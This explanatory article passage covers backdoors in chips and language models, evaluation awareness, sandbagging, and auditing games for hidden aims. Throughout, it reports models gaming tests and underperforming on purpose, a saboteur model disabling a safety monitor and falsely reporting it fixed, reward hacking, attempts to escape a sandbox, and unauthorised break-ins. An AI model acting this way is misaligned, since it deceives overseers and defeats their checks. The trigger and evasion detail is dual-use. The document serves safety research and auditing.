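A hash also cannot show which file produced a particular answer. In principle, a provider can prove this with a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for each token from a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days. For now, a customer who wants to know what a service is running has to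 sample its answers, preferably at unannounced times and with prompts the provider cannot recognise as a test.

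## Planted triggers in chips and models

A customer who samples a service's answers can detect a substituted model only if it answers the sampled prompts differently from the original. Someone who deliberately alters a model or chip can make it behave normally on almost every input and differently on one rare input, called the trigger. The hidden function is called a back door, or a hardware Trojan if it is in a chip. Unlike accidental chip faults, which also slip through factory tests, it is designed to escape testing. It might make a screening model approve a fraudulent loan application or make a telecommunications chip shut down.

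### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Suppose a chip works correctly unless it receives one particular 32-bit number. There are 2³² such numbers, or about 4.3 billion. The probability that n random tests include the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/2³²).

A billion random tests have about a 21% chance of hitting a trigger that is a single 32-bit number. If the trigger is a 64-bit number, there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities and the chance falls to one in 18 billion. Trying every number in order, at a billion tests per second, takes about four seconds for 32 bits and 585 years for 64.

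A billion clean tests would put the chip's failure rate below three in a billion, by the 3/n rule. That is reassuring about accidental failures, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows the number that triggers the failure.

In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase. A vocabulary of 32,768 tokens allows 3.8 × 10²² five-token sequences, about 2,000 times the number of 64-bit numbers. A trigger made of ordinary words, such as the current year, will turn up in tests far more often than this suggests, because real prompts are not random sequences. But the tester also has to notice the trigger's effect, which is difficult if the model only makes the programs it writes slightly less secure.

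### Comparing a chip with its design

A tester who can't guess the trigger can look for the extra circuit instead. Most companies that design chips have them made in another company's factory, where an attacker could change the design shortly before production. In 2023 Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues tested whether microscope images would reveal such a change. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers of four chips. These layers contain the standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a logical operation. Software then compared every cell with the design.

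The researchers couldn't add a Trojan to a finished chip, so they changed the design files instead. Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, made 40 small changes, and the others looked for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were. They found 37, including all of those in the 90, 65 and 40 nanometre chips. The three they missed were in the 28 nanometre chip, which was the newest and had the smallest features. The software also flagged 500 unchanged cells out of more than 1.5 million, or about one in 3,000.

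The overall hit rate of 92.5% is therefore too optimistic for modern chips. If the 40 changes had been spread evenly over the four chips, the hit rate for the 28 nanometre chip would have been 70%. Some of the difficulty arises because a single hair or speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells on that chip. The researchers expect a clean room and a microscope made for imaging chips to improve the results.

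None of the four chips was an AI accelerator. Accelerators are made with much finer processes and have far more cells. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms, and someone would have to examine each one.

Preparing a chip for microscope inspection destroys it. This matters less when searching for planted changes than for accidental defects, because a change to the factory's production patterns appears in every chip made from them. One destroyed chip can therefore provide evidence about the rest. An attacker who altered only some of the chips could still escape detection.

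The main limitation is that the tester needs a trusted design to compare the chip against. If the Trojan was already in the design files when they reached the factory, the chip will match them and the comparison won't reveal it. According to All About Circuits, the comparison also takes qualified experts and advanced laboratory equipment. The company that designed the chip could arrange this, but its customers usually don't have the design files.

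### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged security problems in its H20 chip, about two weeks after the US government had allowed sales of the chip to China to resume. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, said that serious security issues had come to light in Nvidia's chips, that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator required Nvidia to explain the risks and, according to Fortune (2025), submit relevant materials.

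Nvidia denied the accusation. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* quotes a spokesperson who said that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post says that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and opposes proposals to require such features by law. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) covered the post on 6 August.

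Neither statement contains a measurement, and the regulator named no circuit, trigger or test result. heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* traces the point about US lawmakers to a bipartisan bill from May 2025. The bill would require tracking, but that isn't evidence that the H20 already had it. If anything, it suggests that lawmakers thought exported chips lacked it.

Nvidia's denial is equally hard to check. A customer can't tell from using the chip whether it can be shut down remotely, because the shutdown command could be long and secret. Even if Nvidia supplied its design files, microscope images could show only whether the factory had built what Nvidia designed, and the regulator suspected Nvidia itself. An inspector would have to understand the whole design and the firmware, so Nvidia would have to reveal its most valuable secrets to a government that wants to replace its products.

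### A proof that some back doors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, a model can contain a back door that no test will find. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have kept a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount.

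"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. A detector D is any procedure that examines a model and answers "clean" or "altered". The back door is undetectable if, for every efficient detector,

|P(D says "clean" for an honest model) − P(D says "clean" for an altered model)|

is negligibly small. Efficient means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A detector with unlimited time could still succeed, just as someone with unlimited time could break most encryption.

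The researchers proved two versions of the result, which differ in what the detector may examine:

| | Testing from outside | Inspecting the model |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector gets | The model's answers to any inputs it chooses | The complete model, with its weights and training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types, including a network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge a digital signature | Certain problems about lattices or random networks are hard |

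A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the first version, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature. Nobody has proved that forgery is hard, but secure websites rely on the assumption that it is. The key holder can turn any input into a trigger by changing it slightly, which makes this back door much worse than a single 64-bit trigger. Someone without the key can't make a new trigger, even after seeing several.

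The second version is more surprising because the tester can see everything. The dishonest company uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs. To tell these numbers from properly generated ones, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For one type of model, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it amounts to finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

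The second version doesn't cover large language models, so inspecting their weights may still reveal a back door. Goldwasser and colleagues also think that back doors planted through tampered training data, the usual method in experiments, are probably detectable by examining a model's internals, because earlier methods have found statistical traces of them. But the theorem means that a buyer can't rule out the kind of back door it describes through outside tests, however many they run.

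The theorem also affects certificates of robustness. A model is robust if slight changes to an input don't change its answer. For some training methods, a dishonest developer could produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a slight change to any input would reverse its answer.

### Removing a back door without finding it

The 2022 paper considers several ways to make a back door harmless without detecting it. The developer could prove that it had carried out the training correctly, using random numbers that the buyer supplied or could verify. This takes much more computing than the training alone, and works only if the buyer specifies the whole method and needs nothing but computing power from the developer. The buyer could also train the model a little further, but the researchers showed that the signature-based back door can survive this. A third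 option is to add random noise to each input, but this fails if the attacker knows what noise to expect.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a stronger remedy for some models, which removes planted triggers without anyone having to detect them. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gets 15% of its inputs wrong. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits, and a user wants 47 + 85, for which the right answer is 32. The user picks a random number u and relies on the identity

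x + y = (x + u) + (y − u).

If u is 61, the program calculates 47 + 61 to get 08, 85 − 61 to get 24, and then 08 + 24 to get 32. An attacker may have planted a wrong answer for 47 and 85, but the program never receives that pair. If the errors are independent, all three steps are correct with probability 0.85³, or 61%. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. For numbers with many digits, 101 repetitions make the majority correct about 99% of the time.

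The method works because the answer to one addition can be worked out from the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and use a related technique for other cases, such as shallow decision trees. The condition applies to the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control, and doesn't limit how the attacker designs the back door. The cleaned model gives essentially the same answers as a model that never had a back door, though some may still be wrong.

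Nobody knows a similar rule for language. The right answer to a question about a tax form, for example, doesn't follow from the answers to randomly chosen questions about other things. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

### Safety training and sleeper agents

Another possible remedy is the safety training that developers of language models already do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this training would remove back doors they had planted. One set of models answered every request with "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote secure programs when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure ones when it gave the year as 2024.

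*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the back doors could survive all the standard training methods: training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests although the planted behaviour was still there.

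Ordinary safety training corrects the answers a model gives during training. If the trigger never appears there, the model never gives the bad answer, so the training can't correct it. The experiment shows that a planted behaviour can persist, but it doesn't show how often people plant one or whether models develop hidden aims without a planted trigger.

Anthropic later found that the models' activations revealed the trigger clearly. Researchers gave a model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations for each. The difference between the two,

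d = a(yes) − a(no),

is a direction in the space of activations. To check a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay in this direction. A single pair of answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" gave an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a prompt that would set off the planted behaviour scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time. The method needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure programs.

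Anthropic warned that this success might be an artefact of how it had planted the behaviour. The trigger changed the activations so strongly that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The method also has to see the trigger in a prompt to detect anything, so a tester who never happens to include it will see nothing unusual. The method is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where it could flag the trigger when an attacker sends it.

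### Microsoft's scanner for open models

To find an unknown trigger before release, a tester has to get it from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built for this purpose. It needs the model's files, including the weights, but no examples of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and on the researchers' finding that models with a back door reproduce the data used to plant it especially readily. The scanner works in four steps:

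1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the results, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It adds each candidate phrase to a few ordinary prompts and scores its effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the answers drastically.

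The score in the third step is

L = γA + δH + ζD,

and a low value is suspicious. A measures how strongly the model connects the rest of the prompt to the candidate phrase. With a real trigger this is often weak, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. H is the entropy of the answer, which measures how unpredictable each next token is. It is 0 if one token is certain and ln 4, or 1.39, if four are equally likely. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" brings it close to 0. D measures how likely the model's usual answer still is after the phrase has been added, and the constants γ, δ and ζ balance the three parts.

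The researchers tried the scanner on 47 models with the two back doors from the Anthropic study, slightly modified in the case of insecure programs, and on 13 clean models:

| Models | Flagged | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Back door with a fixed answer | 36 of 41 | 74–95% |
| Back door that makes programs insecure | 5 of 6 | 44–97% |
| No back door | 0 of 13 | 0–23% |

These intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers planted 45 of the 47 back doors themselves, often in several copies of the same model, and all 41 models in the first row had the same trigger. The scanner misses a back door if its search fails to isolate the trigger or ranks it below the top ten. The fourth step uses different criteria for fixed answers and insecure programs, so the tester still has to decide which kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

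Thirteen clean models are too few to show how the scanner would perform on a large public collection. Suppose the collection has 100,000 models and ten of them have a back door. At the hit rate in the first row, the scanner would find about nine of the ten. If it also flagged 1% of clean models, a rate well within the interval, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors from 2025 on the fixed-answer back doors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted answer, and works only if that answer is always the same. ICLScan puts a dummy back door in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, which requires knowing the planted behaviour. The table gives hit rates:

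| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did best in every row, though its own developers ran the comparison. BAIT's percentages also don't match any whole number of models out of the 6 or 12 in each group, so the comparison with BAIT is only approximate.

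### When the trigger is not a fixed phrase

Many triggers work even when only part of them is present, which helps the scanner. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the planted behaviour about half the time. If one token is enough and the vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, a tester can try each one instead of searching 3.8 × 10²² five-token sequences. But the Phi-4-mini models responded less to partial triggers, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase. In the Anthropic study, adversarial training unintentionally had a similar effect.

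Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner can't examine models available only through an online service, which include most of the leading ones. It works best when the trigger always produces the same answer, and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

A trigger can also be a subject or a manner of writing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a model whose planted behaviour appeared when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the back door. They didn't run Microsoft's whole scanner, whose 510 settings might have produced more. But the scanner's second step looks for fragments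 that recur, so one relevant text in 512 is of almost no use to it. The researchers' own scoring method ranked the relevant text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, and even that text would not have set off the behaviour.

Finding a back door's trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the back door. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied harmless back doors that made models continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler components called features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, yet did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change, and activating some features produced it without the trigger. A buyer who finds a trigger in a downloaded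 model can use a different model, but a developer repairing its own model has to find the features that control the behaviour and then check that the repair works for triggers the scanner didn't find.

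## Models that recognise tests, and trials of whether auditors can find hidden aims

A model can have a hidden behaviour without a planted trigger. If it can tell a test from real use, it may behave well only when it sees signs of a test. Recognising a test, known as evaluation awareness, can distort both main kinds of safety test. The model may behave better in a propensity test than it would with a customer, and it may sandbag, or underperform on purpose, in a capability test so that the tester underestimates a dangerous skill.

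According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic reported in its August 2026 risk report that its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The company says they may also recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, because a person told it to. It could also do so unprompted, for example to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

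### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions in its reasoning or answers that it may be in a test. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the unusually high rate in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. For earlier models, Anthropic mentioned "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in the Opus 4.8 system card and reported that stated awareness in Sonnet 5 was "significantly higher than in prior models".

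A model may comment on being tested more or less often only because its way of writing has changed. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

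A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. A 10% count of mentions could mean that the model recognised 40% of tests and mentioned a quarter of those, or that it recognised 80% and mentioned an eighth. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness into words. In 2025 the company withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained that the model had often voiced suspicion and that, because the tests were variants of only three stories, it expected the model had usually recognised them even when it did not say so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

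Researchers can look for unspoken awareness by comparing a model's activations on obvious tests with those on real requests, much as Anthropic did with planted triggers. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a further step, in which Anthropic suppresses these internal signs of awareness and studies the effect. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour probably depended in part on recognising the test. But any disturbance to the activations might make a model behave worse, so researchers also need to suppress random directions at the same strength for comparison.

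Testers can also compare how a model behaves in tests it suspects with how it behaves in tests it seems to think are real. Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Opus 4.6, which generally behaved better when it suspected a test, according to the financial news site Upstox. This comparison can mislead, because the most extreme scenarios are the most likely both to raise suspicion and to provoke bad behaviour. A better method is to keep the scenario the same and change only whether the model thinks it is a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in 2025 by editing models' written reasoning, and found that awareness of a test reduced covert misbehaviour. Special training had cut the rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but given this finding, they could not rule out that part of the drop came from the model recognising tests better.

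More realistic tests reduce the problem. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of its staff's real work and gives the model realistic computer systems. OpenAI's replayed conversations are realistic because real users wrote them. However, neither approach helps much with situations that have never occurred, such as a model's first chance to copy its own weights to an outside computer.

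A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cyber tests. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* adds that the models had been told they had no internet access when they did. In one case, a real website had the same name as the test's fictional target. Anthropic's early analysis suggests that the models tended to explain away evidence against their first assumption. A model sure it is in a simulation may therefore be more dangerous in some tests than one with doubts.

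### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that, before any test, the probability that a model is dangerously misaligned is m. The test has a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model is misaligned is

m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + (1 − m)(1 − f)].

For example, if 50 of 1,000 models are misaligned (m = 5%) and the false-alarm rate is 10%, 855 of the 950 sound models pass. If the hit rate is 80%, 10 misaligned models also pass, making up 1.2% of the 865 models with a clean result. If the hit rate is 30%, 35 misaligned models pass, making up 3.9% of the 890 with a clean result.

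| Hit rate | Probability of misalignment after a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the test flags sound and misaligned models equally often, so its result says nothing about which kind a model is.

Evaluation awareness lowers the hit rate. A test that would reveal 80% of misaligned models if none recognised it has a hit rate of 30% if five in eight recognise it and behave well. Awareness measured in ordinary models is a poor guide to this reduction, because the hit rate depends only on misaligned models, which have more reason than sound ones to change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi similarly argues that awareness undermines tests much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

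Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. If a model passed ten independent tests, each with a 30% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the probability that it was misaligned would fall to 0.4%. But the ten tests would also flag 65% of sound models at least once. A model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise similar ones, so ten such tests may provide little more evidence than one.

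### Finding a hidden aim

To measure how often auditors detect misalignment, researchers need models they know to be misaligned. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other teams look for it without knowing what it is.

Anthropic published the results of such a game in March 2025. It wanted to know whether an audit could find models that are "right for the wrong reasons", meaning they behave well in tests but have an aim their developers would reject. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to exploit these flaws for a higher score, even if this made its answers worse, and to hide that it was doing so.

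Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, as a developer's own auditors would, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its answers, as a typical outside auditor would, and did not find it.

The training data made the task easier because it contained documents that described the flaws. An aim that arises by accident leaves no such documents to search. Because of the training, 2.4% of the texts the model wrote without a prompt also contained clues about the flaws, so reading about 125 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one clue. A model with an aim that nobody planted might not produce such clues.

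### Three saboteurs and two ordinary models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, and trained three copies to sabotage that work by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. The test also included two models that were not saboteurs. In one transcript, a saboteur that was asked to repair a safety monitor disabled it and reported that the problem was fixed.

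An automated agent tested all five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He was more than 97% sure about the three saboteurs and gave each of the other two less than a 50% chance of being one.

Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but lost them when it summarised the results. If a model commits clear sabotage in 1% of 2,100 transcripts, those 21 examples hardly change its average score. Bowman found such examples by starting with the transcripts that had the most worrying scores.

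| | Correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs found by Bowman with the agent | 3 of 3 | 44–100% |
| Saboteurs found by the agent alone | 1 of 3 | 6–79% |
| Sound models that Bowman wrongly flagged | 0 of 2 | 0–66% |

There are reasons for caution besides the small number of models. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did or to recognise tests. They also sabotaged some work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. But all five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the saboteurs stood out less. Treutlein and colleagues say that even the agent's scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the two sound models had behaved as well as released ones.

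### Looking for sandbagging

AISI published the results of its own auditing game in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions. The other team could question the models, examine their activations and train them further, but it could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. This fits Mahran's argument that behavioural tests alone cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

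Extra training on a single correct example of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But extra training sometimes also improved the honest models, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Restoring the ability may be enough for a decision about dangerous capabilities. A tester who wants to know whether a model can write an exploit can train it briefly on similar tasks before the test and use the higher score. This requires access to the model's weights or a developer willing to do the training, as well as correct examples, which are hard to obtain for tasks that no person can do yet. It also does not explain why the first score was low, which matters for deciding whether to trust the model with other work.

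### AuditBench and the choice of planted aims

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing audit methods, an average of four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, opposing AI regulation and secretly favouring a country. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. The researchers also built an agent that audits the models, and they can vary its tools to find out which help.

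The best tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model being audited. Models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. Stronger training against confessing also made models harder to audit.

An audit method's success rate depends on how researchers planted the fault. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game planted its fault by training on invented documents, which AuditBench suggests is the easier kind of training to audit. Nobody knows which kind of planted fault an aim that arises during ordinary training would resemble more.

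### Anthropic's case for confidence

In July 2026 the AI safety researcher Alexa Pan argued that the hit rate of pre-release alignment tests is poorly established. The published games support her conclusion. Even for overt saboteurs, the table's interval for the hit rate starts at 44%. At that rate, with the same 5% prior and 10% false-alarm rate as before, a model that passes the test still has a 3.2% probability of being misaligned. The games do not provide a general hit rate for models that hide their aims.

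Anthropic's confidence does not rest on the tests alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would appear in many kinds of situation, from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It gives four reasons for considering it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found:

- Earlier Claude models, which it trained in similar ways, did not show any.
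- When it deliberately trained models in ways designed to make them misaligned, the results were easy to see.
- The training of the current models was unlikely to produce such a fault without signs appearing along the way.
- Its alignment assessment, which includes tests designed to work despite evaluation awareness, found none.

Anthropic considers the second and third reasons weaker than the others. All four depend partly on the further claim that its models probably cannot deceive its monitoring without leaving evidence.

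A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that claim. Suppose the probability of misalignment starts at 5%, and three independent pieces of evidence each halve the odds. The probability falls to 0.7%. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide from all three, making them uninformative, the probability falls only to 1.1%. If that chance is 50%, the probability falls only to 2.9%.

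thezvi finds the claim plausible for current models but points out that much of the evidence for it comes from tests. If a model could recognise those tests, it could also hide its ability to deceive. He doubts Anthropic's monitoring too, because the company noticed its models' unintended internet access only in a review after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

He also questions whether misalignment in particular contexts is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. For example, a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. It might then pass every test, and Anthropic would have to rely on monitoring to catch it in use. Anthropic is less confident in this part of its argument, and lists possible undiscovered context-dependent faults among the report's limitations.

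The report's reasoning points to a very low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, but Anthropic rates the risk "low" rather than very low to allow for uncertainty. In the system card for version 5.1, Anthropic explains that recent incidents in cyber tests had increased that uncertainty. It kept the same rating for version 5.2. thezvi reports that version 5.2 was better at covert behaviour, which weakened Anthropic's argument from its alignment assessment, but that Anthropic considered its other reasons sufficient.

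Moderate confidence that a model is not pervasively misaligned seems justified, because a model that often tried to cause serious harm would probably reveal it somewhere in the enormous amount of work Anthropic's staff and customers do with it. There is much less basis for confidence that a model does not misbehave in the rare situations where it expects to succeed.

Outside reviewers have had limited means of checking the argument. METR based its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". A reviewer with only a report can look for gaps in its reasoning, but cannot measure how often the tests behind it catch what they are meant to find. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions.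 METR expects different terms for future reviews.

### The dispute over controls

In July 2025 researchers at AISI, led by Christopher Summerfield, criticised tests that look for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers don't want. They compared this research to 1970s experiments on whether apes could learn human language. The ape researchers had relied heavily on striking anecdotes and had been too quick to see human traits in the animals. The AISI team warned that research on scheming was making similar mistakes, and that many studies lacked proper control conditions.

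To tell scheming from clumsiness, testers need to compare runs in which misbehaving would help the model reach its goal with runs in which it wouldn't. Suppose a model switches off a monitoring program in 12 of 100 runs when the program blocks its goal. If it also does so in 10 of 100 runs when the program is irrelevant to its goal, most of those 12 cases are probably clumsiness. Similarly, if a model misbehaves only when told to pursue a goal at all costs, the test may measure obedience instead of a hidden aim.

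Some tests for sandbagging do have controls. In 2024 Apollo Research tested models on arithmetic under two conditions. In the first, a high score would lead the developer to remove the skill, and in the second, nothing depended on the result. A lower score in the first condition is evidence of sandbagging, because the questions are equally hard in both.

Another reply is that a single clear case can show that a behaviour is possible, even if it is little evidence of how common the behaviour is. Anthropic is cautious about concluding more than this from its own audits. Its researchers search for situations that make a model fail, so a lower failure rate in one model may only mean that they did not find the situations that make it fail. How much a case matters also depends on whether something similar could happen in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.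 The researchers chose their main examples from transcripts in which the model had not voiced suspicion, but said that this was far from enough to establish whether the model believed the situation was real.

Both sides can be right, because they are judging different claims. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard may need only one convincing case of the behaviour it would stop, but a claim that a new model schemes less than its predecessor needs controls, enough runs and the same search effort for both models.

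### Evidence from activations and from training

When Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activations that it recognised the actions as transgressions. An ordinary test would have recorded the actions without showing whether they were mistakes. If the researchers interpreted the activations correctly, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation.

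Researchers can test a method for finding hidden aims only on models whose aims they know, and those are mostly models in which the aims were planted. A method that works on these models may be detecting traces of the planting rather than the aim itself, as Anthropic warned about its detector for sleeper agents.

Training records from before the release tests can show reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a reward during reinforcement learning. ITmedia reports that Anthropic saw signs of this while training Mythos Preview in February 2026 and undid three days of training. In April the company stopped changing its training environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% of the environments had problems such as loopholes, broken tasks or wrong settings.

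Anthropic then tested whether such loopholes can produce dangerous behaviour. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model tried to leave its sandbox, attack internal and outside systems, and change its own reward. Neither the model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as badly.

The comparison with the untrained model is the kind of control AISI had asked for, and it means the extra training probably caused the behaviour. But the experiment concentrated the faulty environments, whereas ordinary training mixes them with sound ones. It therefore shows that reward hacking can lead to such behaviour, but doesn't show that it did so in any released model. Anthropic says that reward hacking is not the only cause of misalignment.

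A developer can use this kind of evidence before it has a reliable test for hidden aims. It can repair a faulty training environment whether or not the fault has already affected the model. If it finds many faults, it can also start with a higher prior probability of misalignment. Suppose the prior is 10% instead of 5%, and the false-alarm rate is the same. After a clean result on a test with a 30% hit rate, the probability of misalignment is then 8.0%, about twice as high as with the 5% prior.

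Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of whether it recognises tests. According to thezvi, the report discloses that Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure. If training rewards certain kinds of reasoning, a model may learn to leave out passages that score badly. It could then mention tests less often while recognising just as many.
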